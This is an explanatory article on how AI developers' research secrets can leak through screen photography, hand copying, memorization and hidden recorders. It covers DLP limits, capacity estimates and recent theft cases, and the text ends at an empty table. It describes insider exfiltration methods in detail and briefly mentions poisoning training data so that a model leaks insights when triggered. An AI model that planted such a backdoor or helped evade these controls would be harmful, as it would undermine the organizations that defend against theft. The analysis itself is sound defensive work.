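# The analog hole: protecting AI research from screen photography, hand copying and memorization

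## Why data controls stop at the screen

The analog hole is the loss of digital control over information once a device presents it in a form that people can see or hear. For example, an engineer at an AI developer might open a training recipe, the document that sets out the data, settings and steps used to train a model. Her job requires her to read it, so the access system lets her open it. She then photographs a few pages on the monitor with her own phone. The company's logs show that she opened the document, as she does most days, but no monitored system records a transfer because no file moved.

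*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight can be as small as a prompt format that someone explains in a few sentences, or as large as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. AI developers also guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which are stored in very large files. Nobody needs to look at weights, so a company can confine them to servers and keep them off laptops altogether. RAND's earlier work on weight security recommends this at the second of its five levels. Researchers do need to read insights, discuss them and turn them into code, so insights keep appearing on screens, and they are often small enough to photograph,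 copy by hand or memorize.

### What the monitoring software inspects

Companies protect documents like the recipe with data loss prevention (DLP) software, which watches files, messages and devices for sensitive data leaving the organization and can block it. They also use egress controls, which are technical limits on what data may leave a network or computer.

Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention*, the documentation for one such product, gives a fair inventory of what DLP covers. An administrator defines what counts as sensitive, for example any file that contains credit card numbers. Software on each laptop then checks files against that definition and responds to particular actions: uploading to a cloud service, pasting into a browser, copying to the clipboard, a USB drive or a network share, printing, sending over Bluetooth, and copying into a remote desktop session.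 For most of these, the administrator can choose to log the action, warn the user or block it. If someone copies a file to a USB drive, the log entry records the user, the time, the file's name and size, a cryptographic hash that identifies its exact contents, the application that made the copy, and the drive's manufacturer, model and serial number.

The computer has to carry out each of these actions for the user, so it can block or log them. Photographing the monitor requires no action from the computer. The display emits the same light whether the person in front of it is reading, copying into a notebook or holding up a phone, and it sends no signal back to the computer that would distinguish these cases.

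Microsoft's product can also scan image files if an administrator has turned on optical character recognition, which extracts text from pictures. A photograph of the recipe could therefore trigger a rule if it later passed through a managed computer, but the product cannot scan it on a personal phone.

Egress controls sit further out, at the edge of the network, and work best against large transfers. The AI developer Anthropic limits the rate of outbound traffic because model weights are so large that a thief would have to move an unusual amount of data, which security systems can detect and cut off. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being noticed. The limits don't protect a few paragraphs about a training technique, which are too small to stand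 out from normal traffic and, in the engineer's case, never pass through the company's network.

### Screenshots and photographs

People use "screen capture" for both software screenshots and photographs of a screen, but only a screenshot requires a program to request the display's pixels from the operating system, which can withhold them. On Windows, according to Microsoft's *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)*, an application can restrict its window to display on a monitor, so that captures made through the standard system features show an empty window or omit it entirely. Microsoft cautions in the same entry that it cannot guarantee protection, for example against someone photographing the screen.

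Remote desktops allow somewhat tighter control, since the document stays on a server and the laptop receives only a picture of it. Microsoft's *Enable screen capture protection in Azure Virtual Desktop & Windows 365* explains how an administrator can block screenshots and screen sharing on the laptop, extend the block to capture tools running on the server, and refuse connections from client programs that cannot enforce it. The block may not work fully with some Mac applications, among other gaps. Still, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include clipboard and screen-capture restrictions in the third of their five insight security levels (ISLs), benchmarks matched to progressively stronger attackers. The third level is meant to hold against insiders and criminal syndicates.

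For physical cameras, Microsoft instead suggests a watermark containing a QR code, to discourage people from taking a photo and to let an administrator trace the session if they do. In the watermark's setup instructions, Microsoft again declines to guarantee protection against photographs.

Raymond Chen's Windows column *What You See Is What You See* considers whether better software could close the gap. A customer had reported as a security flaw that he could take a screenshot of an e-mail protected by Office's rights management, a feature that restricts what recipients may do with a message. Chen points out that even if the graphics system refused to release the protected pixels, the reader could open the message over a remote connection and capture it at the other end. If the remote software also blocked capture, the reader could use a web browser, and if the browser blocked it too, a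 digital camera. If some future monitor could disrupt cameras, the reader could still copy the words with pencil and paper, or memorize them and recite them to a friend.

The early steps in that sequence are engineering problems, and products like Microsoft's remote desktop deal with some of them. The later ones are harder to fix in software, because anyone who can read a display can copy from it. Chen concludes that rights management is "a deterrent, not a security boundary", useful mainly for preventing accidents such as forwarding a message outside the project team.

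### From film copying to research secrets

The term "analog hole" comes from disputes over copy protection for film and music. By the late 1990s publishers were selling works in digital formats that restricted copying, but televisions and loudspeakers needed an ordinary analog signal, which anyone with the right equipment could record without those restrictions. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the film studios' trade body, listed closing the analog hole as the second of its content-protection goals in a June 2002 report to the Senate (MPAA, 2002). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had already attacked the plan in a text that the Politech mailing list circulated as *Hollywood Wants to Plug the "Analog Hole"*, arguing that the studios wanted to lock away flexible, general-purpose technology to protect their business. By November, the MPAA was reporting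 in its *Content Protection Status Report III* (2002) that a promising solution had suffered a setback over the summer.

The studios then turned to legislation. In *Testimony of Chris Cookson* (2006), written for a Senate committee, the chief technology officer of Warner Bros. recalled that his parent company had come to the same committee in 2002 with three problems it thought the market alone could not solve, including the analog hole. A House bill from December 2005 would have required devices that digitize analog video to preserve copy-control signals in the picture. In *The Analog Hole* (2006), the published record of a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Electronics Association objected that one of the two proposed signals failed 42 percent of the time and visibly altered 29 percent of the test clips, according to its developer's own documents. The bill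 was sent to a subcommittee and apparently went no further.

Shapiro also quoted Cookson's admission that the measures were "not intended to resist determined commercial pirates". They were meant to show ordinary customers what copying was allowed. The studios faced millions of households they could not identify, so any remedy had to work automatically, inside machines the households owned.

An AI developer worried about its training recipe has more control over who sees it than a film studio has over its audience. Few people can open the document, and the company knows who they are. It owns the computers, can set rules for the room, and can dismiss or sue anyone who breaks them. It can reasonably hope to trace a leak to one of a few known employees, which the studios' proposals for household recorders did not attempt. But imperfect copies are a greater threat to the developer. A blurred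 or incomplete copy of a film is worth much less than the original, and a plot summary is no substitute for watching it, whereas a training technique can be worth just as much in a crooked photograph or a paraphrase, at least to a rival with the computing power and staff to use it.

The term has also broadened since 2006, when it referred to the analog connection between a set-top box and a television. Shapiro, speaking for manufacturers who opposed the bill, argued to the committee that this hole hardly mattered because pirated films came from other sources. He said that 90 percent of pirated copies came from handheld camcorders, according to the MPAA's website, and that industry insiders had leaked 77 percent of the films on file-sharing networks, according to an AT&T study. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Shapiro treated camcorders and insiders as separate problems from the analog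 hole, but a research laboratory has to worry about both cameras pointed at screens and insiders with legitimate access.

### Photograph, hand copy and memory

The engineer can take what she reads out of the building in three ways: by photographing or filming the screen, by copying it by hand, or by remembering it. Hand copying here includes anything she writes, draws or retypes on something the company does not monitor. A photograph keeps everything in the frame, including the layout and any identifying mark laid over the document. A hand copy keeps the words and numbers but not the image. She may remember only the idea, but for a compact technique the idea can be most of the value.

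Outsiders can use the same channels if they get close enough to someone else's screen. The simplest way is shoulder surfing, which means looking at the screen in person, such as in an open office, at a conference or on a train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute in which hired testers tried to pick up sensitive information by eye at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent of attempts took less than 15 minutes. These results suggest that ordinary offices do little to prevent shoulder surfing, but the experiment counted sensitive information in general, so it doesn't show how likely a stranger is to come away with a usable training method.

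A planted camera takes more effort to set up, because someone has to enter the building or tamper with something going into it. After that, it can record continuously with nobody present. An attacker might also aim a long lens through a window or take over a camera already in the room, such as one in a conferencing system or an employee's phone. In all these cases, the person logged in at the screen may have done nothing wrong, but a mark identifying their session may lead investigators to suspect them first.

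A company can try to prevent copying through any of these channels, deter people from doing it, or trace copies after they leak. Deterrence leaves copying possible but makes it riskier for the person who does it. Tracing is meant to link a leaked item to a session and then, with further evidence, to a person. Much of the deterrent effect presumably depends on people believing that tracing works.

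Photography can still be prevented, deterred or traced, but prevention has to come from outside the computer, such as a rule that phones stay out of the room. A visible screen watermark, such as a code identifying the user or session, can deter the photographer and can help trace the leak if it appears in the picture. Marks hidden inside the file are less reliable because photographing a screen adds optical noise that can destroy them, as Cheng, Ji and colleagues (2021) point out in *mID*. Their alternative shapes moiré, the rippled pattern that appears when a camera photographs an electronic screen, so that it encodes an identity. In tests with five displays and six smartphones, they recovered the right identity 96 percent of the time on average. Tracing a leak with any of these methods requires the company to obtain the leaked image, and a photograph sent privately to a competitor may never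 surface.

A mark in the image does not help trace a hand copy, which can be traced only if the text itself differs from reader to reader. A canary trap gives each recipient a slightly different version, so a leaked copy shows its source. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add canary traps at their fourth level, which is designed to defend against capable state intelligence services. A company can also forbid people to take notes out of a room, but that is probably harder to enforce than a ban on phones.

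Memorization is the hardest of these leaks to control. Nobody can stop a reader from remembering what she has read, so prevention depends on limiting what she reads in the first place, through compartmentalization, which divides secrets so that each person sees only the part their work needs. Nondisclosure agreements and the threat of a lawsuit provide deterrence, but it is limited because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe, former employees may not realize that something they know is proprietary. Tracing mostly fails because a paraphrase in a meeting at a new employer carries no mark, and a rival that starts using the technique may have discovered it independently.

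## Estimating what a camera, a pen or a memory can carry

Restricting who can see a document slows research, so a lab needs some idea of which secrets are small enough to photograph, copy by hand or memorize. For a rough estimate, suppose a monitor shows 60 lines of 80 characters, so one legible photograph holds at most 4,800 characters. Suppose also that the photographer takes a picture every five seconds, including the time to scroll.

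### A training recipe and a weight file

If the engineer's recipe runs to 300 lines, she needs five photographs and less than half a minute.

Weights are binary data, so to photograph them, someone must first display the file's bytes as characters, for example in hexadecimal notation, which uses two characters per byte. A full screen then holds 2,400 bytes. A 10 GB file needs about 4.2 million photographs, or some 240 days of nonstop shooting. A 1 TB file needs about 417 million photographs, which takes 66 years.

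Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, provide a check on those sizes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion learned numbers. At one byte each, they fill about 670 GB, which would take 280 million photographs to copy from a screen. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion, so 1 TB is a fair figure for a large model. A 10 GB file holds about five billion numbers at two bytes each, enough for a small model that runs on a good laptop.

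Even at one photo every half second instead of every five seconds, the 1 TB file would take more than six years to copy, though the 10 GB file would take only 24 days. Denser display codes would also increase the rate, but producing them requires software on the computer that holds the weights, where digital controls can detect it. The thief would also struggle to correct copying errors. A specialist can often guess a smudged digit in a recipe from context, but hexadecimal weights offer almost no context.

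### Handwriting and recall

If a person handwrites 100 characters a minute, or about 20 words, and each line averages 40 characters, copying all 300 lines of the recipe takes two hours. The average is low because lines of code and settings rarely fill the width of a screen. Someone who understands the recipe would copy far less, because most of any recipe is standard practice that a rival's staff already know. If 30 lines depart from that practice, copying them takes 12 minutes. Handwriting is slow but adequate for stealing industrial secrets. South Korean prosecutors allege that a Samsung researcher took hundreds of chip-making steps to a Chinese competitor in handwritten notes.

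Recall is harder to estimate. If a specialist who reads a document once can write down 20 separate points the next day, at 50 characters each, that is 1,000 characters. The 20 is a guess, which a lab could replace with a measurement by asking a few researchers to write down what they remember a day after reading a document. Someone who has worked with the recipe for a year could probably rebuild most of it from memory.

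| Material | Camera | Handwriting | Memory after one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trick, described in 400 characters | 1 photograph | 4 minutes | All of it |
| 300-line recipe | 5 photographs, under 30 seconds | 2 hours | The main departures from standard practice |
| 10 GB of weights | 4.2 million photographs, 240 days | 380 years | Nothing usable |
| 1 TB of weights | 417 million photographs, 66 years | 38,000 years | Nothing usable |

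Talking is faster than writing. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues coded their discussions with experts, they defined an insight partly as something a person might be able to convey in a 30-minute call. At 150 words a minute, such a call carries about 4,500 words, more than the whole recipe contains.

### What the experts rated

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assessed these channels using expert judgment rather than calculating their capacity. They recruited 20 specialists for a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten attending in person and ten contributing separately, and published the results in July 2026. Participants filled in worksheets beforehand and judged, yes or no, whether attackers at each of five levels of capability could feasibly use each method of attack. The weakest attacker is roughly one person with some security expertise, several days and $1,000. The strongest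 is a top-priority operation by a leading state, with around 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The researchers combined the answers into five-point scores, which they compared with scores for the available defenses. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

The resulting catalog lists 44 methods of attack, or vectors, in nine categories. The team took 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of weight security and added six specific to insights:

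- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- shoulder surfing
- elicitation, in which someone steers an innocent-looking conversation toward a secret
- risks from former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights when something triggers it

Only the last of these depends on a computer to carry the secret out. The other five rely on someone seeing, hearing or remembering it, which is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic. Visual surveillance alone can be enough to steal insights, but for weights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as one step in a much more complicated operation.

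The experts considered several attack vectors feasible even for the weakest attackers, including former employees, exposed passwords and misconfigured systems. They worried most about human intelligence, which means recruiting, manipulating or deceiving people.

These ratings are more useful for deciding where to look for leaks than for estimating how often they happen, because averaging 20 yes-or-no judgments of feasibility does not produce a probability. Security specialists dominated the panel, and only one participant had expertise in AI research, although judging how much a researcher can remember, and how much of it a rival could use, largely requires that expertise. Participants' backgrounds also seem to have shaped their opinions. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was worth its cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought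 it essential against states. The team does not present the catalog as exhaustive.

Their list of what makes an insight easy or hard to protect is more useful for a lab's planning. Four properties affect how an insight can leak: its size and complexity, how many people need access to it, the medium it exists in (such as code, slides or someone's head), and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Two more affect its value to a thief: how well it works on other models and hardware (transferability), and how long it stays useful and unknown to others (shelf life).

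The researchers found no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't count on its most valuable insights being bulky. For example, workshop participants thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

### What a few lines can be worth

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He gave no example, and he had a reason to make the stakes sound high because he was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage.

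Still, the sum isn't hard to reach. In the same conversation, he said training costs were heading from $100 million toward $10 billion. On a $1 billion training run, a trick that makes training about 11 percent more efficient saves $100 million. The dollar value depends on who steals it, because the same trick saves a group with a $1 million budget at most $100,000.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite about threefold a year for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, and Amodei put the fall in cost at roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay giving its writer's own view, offers a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. According to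 the essay, all such estimates rest on poor data, partly because outsiders often don't know how much computing power a model used. The uncertainty ranges of published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

These rates can be used to roughly convert efficiency into time. If a trick multiplies efficiency by *g* and the field improves by a factor of *r* each year, the trick equals log *g* / log *r* years of general progress. A 1.5-fold gain equals about four and a half months when *r* is 3, and about two months when *r* is 10. Faster progress therefore shortens the lead from any one stolen trick, although it also leaves more tricks to steal.

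The size of a secret matters most if a few compact ideas account for most of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some evidence that they do. It attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing power, to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. Chinchilla rebalancing contributed a further factor of 3.7, and a researcher can state it in one sentence: for the same computing budget, train a smaller model on more data. The innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale together contributed only a factor of 2.6. But Epoch AI points out in its essay that the experiments used at most 10^18 arithmetic operations and that the paper extrapolates to 10^23, so the exact shares could change at realistic scales.

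Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, instead found that better data contributed more than better model recipes. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had improved efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold. Data is much harder to get out through the analog hole than a recipe. Even the 2019 collection, about nine billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), would fill some 7.5 million screens if each token averages four characters.

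Data work still isn't safe. Part of the improvement came from filtering, for example by training a classifier to predict which text will make a model better, and the idea behind such a filter can be described in one sentence even though the filtered collection is enormous. Patel and Han also caution that their small models may benefit more from careful filtering than large ones do, and that better model designs may have contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible.

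Labs sometimes treat even a handful of numbers as sensitive. In November 2026 OpenAI released a history of its pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing it took some consideration because it shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that labs rarely share such data. The OpenAI history covers 13 models, so someone could have copied it onto the back of an envelope. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. A rival could learn from this that something had changed at OpenAI, but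 could not learn what the change was.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows similar caution at Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, had unusually deep access to the company. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is the company's own view of what its secrets are worth, but Anthropic acted on it even though doing so weakened a public account of its safety.

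### Where the comparison weakens

Some insights are large engineering systems, but their size gives them little protection from cameras. At 60 lines to a screen, a training pipeline of 50,000 lines fills 834 photographs, which take about 70 minutes. Hand copying it would take more than eight working weeks, and nobody could memorize it. The thief's main obstacles come after the photographs are taken. The code probably depends on internal libraries, data and hardware settings that are not in the pictures, and a team would have to turn the images back into software that runs. Paging through hundreds of screens in a row might also look odd in an access log.

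Other insights are skills that nobody has written down, such as recognizing early that a training run is going wrong. A camera can't capture these skills, but an experienced employee takes them with her when she changes jobs, along with her knowledge of which approaches failed. The experts in RAND's study counted knowledge of what does not work as part of an insight, and it can spare a competitor months of expensive experiments. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, excluding earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware served many purposes, so the difference doesn't measure the cost of failed experiments, but it does show that the final run may account for only a small part of a model's cost.

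A thief also needs computing power, and for some ideas a great deal of it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that help little or even do harm in small training runs, and help more as the runs grow. Epoch AI's essay cites measurements from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that fit this pattern. A transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. A small group that steals such an idea may be unable to use it, or even to check that it works, but could still sell it to someone with more computers. This narrows the likely buyers to well-funded companies and states, but those are the rivals a leading lab worries about most.

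Rediscovery also limits the damage. If a competitor would have found a technique in three months anyway, stealing it saves them three months at most. Some advantages last only weeks, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, while others might last years. Releasing a product can also end the secrecy. Once people could use models that reasoned step by step before answering, the general idea was no longer secret, though the training methods might still have been.

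A thief who steals weights, by contrast, can run the model at once, without repeating any of the research or training, and may be able to learn something about the lab's methods by studying it. But a weight file is only one model, and its value falls as methods improve. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year, a competitor could match the stolen model two years later with a ninth of the original computing power. An insight can improve every model that a competitor trains until something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Someone who had stolen this method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every later language model they trained more usable.

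The weights are more valuable than the insights to a criminal group without a data center. A rival lab with plenty of chips might prefer the insights, which, unlike the weights, it can capture with a phone camera.

### When the photograph shows a password

A photograph can still help someone steal weights if it shows a credential, which is a password, access key or other secret that a computer accepts as proof of identity. An access key might be 40 characters long, so it fits in the corner of one picture. People do leave credentials in view. RAND's earlier weight-security study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues quote, reports that 57 percent of employees write passwords on sticky notes.

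An attacker with a working credential from a photograph can sign in as its owner and may then look for ways to reach more sensitive systems. The weights still have to leave through a network or on a storage device, so the attacker faces the digital controls that the engineer with her phone avoided, including limits on outbound traffic and any requirement for a second proof of identity. A credential can also expire, and the company can cancel it as soon as it learns of the photograph, which it cannot do with a training technique.

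A lab would therefore be wrong to conclude from the capacity calculation that screens don't matter for protecting weights. A credential's importance depends on what it unlocks, regardless of its length.

### Ranking a lab's own secrets

A lab can turn all this into a ranking without a complicated scoring system:

1. Describe each secret as briefly as possible for a specialist at a rival lab, leaving out anything already public, and count the characters.
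2. Find the most limited channel that can carry the description. A secret that someone can remember after one reading is the most exposed, followed by one that takes an hour or less to write down, and then by one that needs a camera.
3. Within each group, put the secrets that the most people see or discuss first, counting slides, chat messages and meetings as well as file permissions.
4. Estimate the gain for a capable rival, in months of progress, and cap it at the time before that rival would probably find the idea or infer it from a product.
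5. Move a secret down if that gain is small, or if only a few organizations could use it and none of them is a likely thief.

A hypothetical small trick, a new schedule for changing the size of a model's learning steps during training, takes 400 characters to describe, and 60 people have seen it on a slide. Anyone who understands it can remember it. If it makes training 1.2 times as efficient, it is worth about two months of progress if efficiency grows threefold a year, or one month if it grows tenfold.

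Another example is a 50,000-line pipeline for selecting training data, which 15 engineers can open. If it triples efficiency, it is worth a year of progress at the slower rate and nearly six months at the faster one. It is much more valuable than the trick but less exposed, because only a camera could capture it and a rival would have to rebuild whatever the photographs left out. The trick is therefore a higher priority for protection against the analog hole, though the pipeline would benefit more from ordinary digital controls on its code.

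The answer changes if the pipeline's designers have written a two-page memo explaining which filters worked, which failed and why. Someone could copy its 6,000 characters with two photographs or in an hour by hand, and a specialist would remember its main findings. Those findings might give a rival with good engineers much of the code's value, so the lab should rank the memo separately, and probably above the trick.

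## Past leaks by photograph, hand copying and hidden device

Since August 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea have charged people in five cases with taking secrets by camera, notebook or hidden recorder, sometimes along with copying files. One case concerns AI research at OpenAI, and the other four concern chips. A chipmaker's process recipe is much like a training recipe, because it lists settings that took years of expensive trials to find, and a specialist can read them off a page. Courts have convicted defendants in only two of the cases, so much of what follows is still alleged.

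### Google and Company 2

In February 2026 a federal grand jury in San Jose indicted three engineers: Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* that they took secrets about processor security, cryptography and other technologies from Google, where both sisters had worked, and from Khosravi's employer, which prosecutors call Company 2. Khosravi had access to sensitive information about Snapdragon, Qualcomm's line of phone chips, according to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*.

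The alleged theft began with Samaneh Ghandali transferring about 300 files between August 2021 and July 2023, many to channels bearing the three defendants' first names on an outside communications platform. Her sister also downloaded documents to a USB drive during an internship. Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She signed an affidavit saying she had shared nothing confidential outside Google, which prosecutors say was false. They say she and Khosravi then looked up how to delete messages and spent months photographing hundreds of screens of Google's and Company 2's information. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly used her phone to take about 24 pictures of Khosravi's work computer. The pictures were opened in Iran on a personal device linked to her.

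She could no longer open documents on Google's systems by then, so the Google screens presumably displayed copies that the couple already had on their personal devices. Google could not have prevented the 24 pictures by changing anything on its own accounts, because they showed another company's secrets on the computer of someone who still worked there. Company 2 did not fire Khosravi until August 2025, 20 months after the trip, which suggests that the photography raised no alarm there at the time. The file transfers exposed the scheme, and investigators probably found the pictures later, through the couple's devices or accounts.

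The Grand Jury's *Indictment* (2026) charges conspiracy to steal trade secrets, theft and attempted theft, and obstruction of official proceedings. Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March 2026, and the court released all three defendants on bond. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations since.

### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, before he took a marketing job at the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells equipment to TSMC. According to the Taipei Times's report on the indictment, he repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC for trade secrets between mid-2023 and the first half of 2025. Tokyo Electron allegedly used the material to improve its etching machines and compete for orders for TSMC's most advanced process, known as 2-nanometer.

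The court found that Chen had photographed, copied and passed on the material, according to Lai and Chan's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026), an Associated Press story. The judge concluded that Chen did so mainly to do better at his own job. Neither news report separates the photographs from the other copies, so it's unclear how much of the leak depended on a camera.

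TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated them internally and filed a complaint on July 8, 2025. Searches and detentions followed within three weeks. Investigators later found some of TSMC's core technology still in Tokyo Electron's cloud storage, and prosecutors added charges against the company in January 2026.

On April 27, 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. Three TSMC employees received six, three and two years, and a second Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended sentence of ten months. The court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but suspended the fine for three years. According to the Taipei Times, the penalty includes NT$100 million in compensation to TSMC and NT$50 million for the public treasury. Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found that it was involved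 as an organization. The ruling was open to appeal.

### Samsung and CXMT

The South Korean case is the best example of copying by hand. The secret was Samsung's Process Recipe Plan for DRAM, the main working memory in computers. It lists roughly 600 manufacturing steps, with the equipment and settings for each. Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won, just over $1 billion, developing the technology. Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT* describes notes that included gas flow ratios, reactor pressures and settings for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits.

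*How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025) relays the prosecution's account from Korean newspapers. A researcher identified only as A wrote out the steps line by line in a Samsung-issued notebook because he thought security staff would easily detect copied files or photographs. He later gave the notebook to B, a former Samsung director who became head of development at the Chinese memory maker CXMT.

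The figure of 600 refers to manufacturing steps, not pages, so the length of the notes depends on how much A wrote for each step. At 100 characters a step, the whole plan would be 60,000 characters long and would take ten hours to write at the speed assumed earlier. The Tom's Hardware article says the notes were taken over five years, but it probably confuses this with the five years Samsung spent on development.

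Reports also disagree about who wrote them. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* suggests it was Jeon, a 56-year-old former Samsung engineer who received 2.9 billion won (about $2 million) from CXMT. But A has reportedly been in China for nearly ten years and is under an Interpol red notice, while Jeon has appeared in person in a Seoul court. If both accounts are right, they can't be the same man. Prosecutors attribute the notebook to A based on handwriting analysis, which is better evidence than a news summary of Jeon's conviction. Jeon could be B, who also moved from Samsung to CXMT, but the published accounts don't establish that.

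The investigation began in January 2024, about eight years after the alleged copying. By then, CXMT had started mass-producing comparable memory. It is unclear what prompted the investigation, but the use of the recipe left evidence. Prosecutors found a 98.2 percent match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's. According to TechSpot, Jeon testified in August 2026 that CXMT had lacked basic laboratories when it started, had never intended to do its own research, and had wanted Samsung's recipe from the beginning. Even with the recipe, CXMT would have had to adjust the steps to its own machines and check that they worked.

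In December 2025, prosecutors announced charges against ten people, five of whom were in detention. A court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison in April 2026 and counted his low pay at Samsung in his favor. A remains out of reach in China.

### Nanya

Yeh Yen-wei, a former senior engineer at the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya, is accused of copying 32 files about the company's DRAM process and planning to take them to a new employer in China for better pay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Engineer used 360-degree cam hidden in bag of snacks*, which cites Taiwan's Freedom Times, he began talking to Chinese recruiters in 2025 and resigned in mid-February 2026, effective mid-April.

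His account still worked during those two months. On the weekend dates of March 28, April 4 and April 5, he allegedly came in late at night or early in the morning with a 360-degree action camera hidden among snacks. He signed in to Nanya's virtual machines, which work like the remote desktops described earlier, opened research documents, and photographed and filmed them.

Nanya's IT security team picked up Bluetooth and Wi-Fi signals from the camera and traced them to Yeh. The detection depended on the camera transmitting, and the company's entrance checks had already missed it. Prosecutors had indicted Yeh by August 2026. The case is still an allegation, and the details come from a single news outlet's summary of another's reporting, which is weak evidence.

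### OpenAI

The analog hole includes spoken conversations as well as screens. Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, is accused of recording conversations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room on September 30, 2026. OpenAI determined that it had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often covered unreleased research, product plans and the company's technical progress.

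ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes how Alfozan came under suspicion. The room had no camera when the recorder was planted, but cameras elsewhere in the offices showed him near the room about six times in September, although he wasn't authorized to use it. He had also asked a workplace productivity tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. After the discovery, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, which recorded him entering and checking behind the television. Some later reports say this footage, from October 5, shows him planting the device, but the device had already been found by then. He also left a bag unattended in another room, with his wallet, his identification and a second recorder inside. OpenAI said its own AI models had helped it understand the device and identify who had planted it.

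Agents arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But somebody listening to research meetings could learn a great deal without accessing any of these.

Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, not with stealing trade secrets. They have since alleged that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, many of which may contain trade secrets, along with AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). If so, the transcripts would have let him search hours of conversation by keyword.

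Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the defense's motion for release said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was over. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that a magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on November 24, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke the release. On December 3 he was still free and due in court for a hearing on that request, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

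### What gave people away

| Case | First known warning | Evidence from the copy or the device |
|---|---|---|
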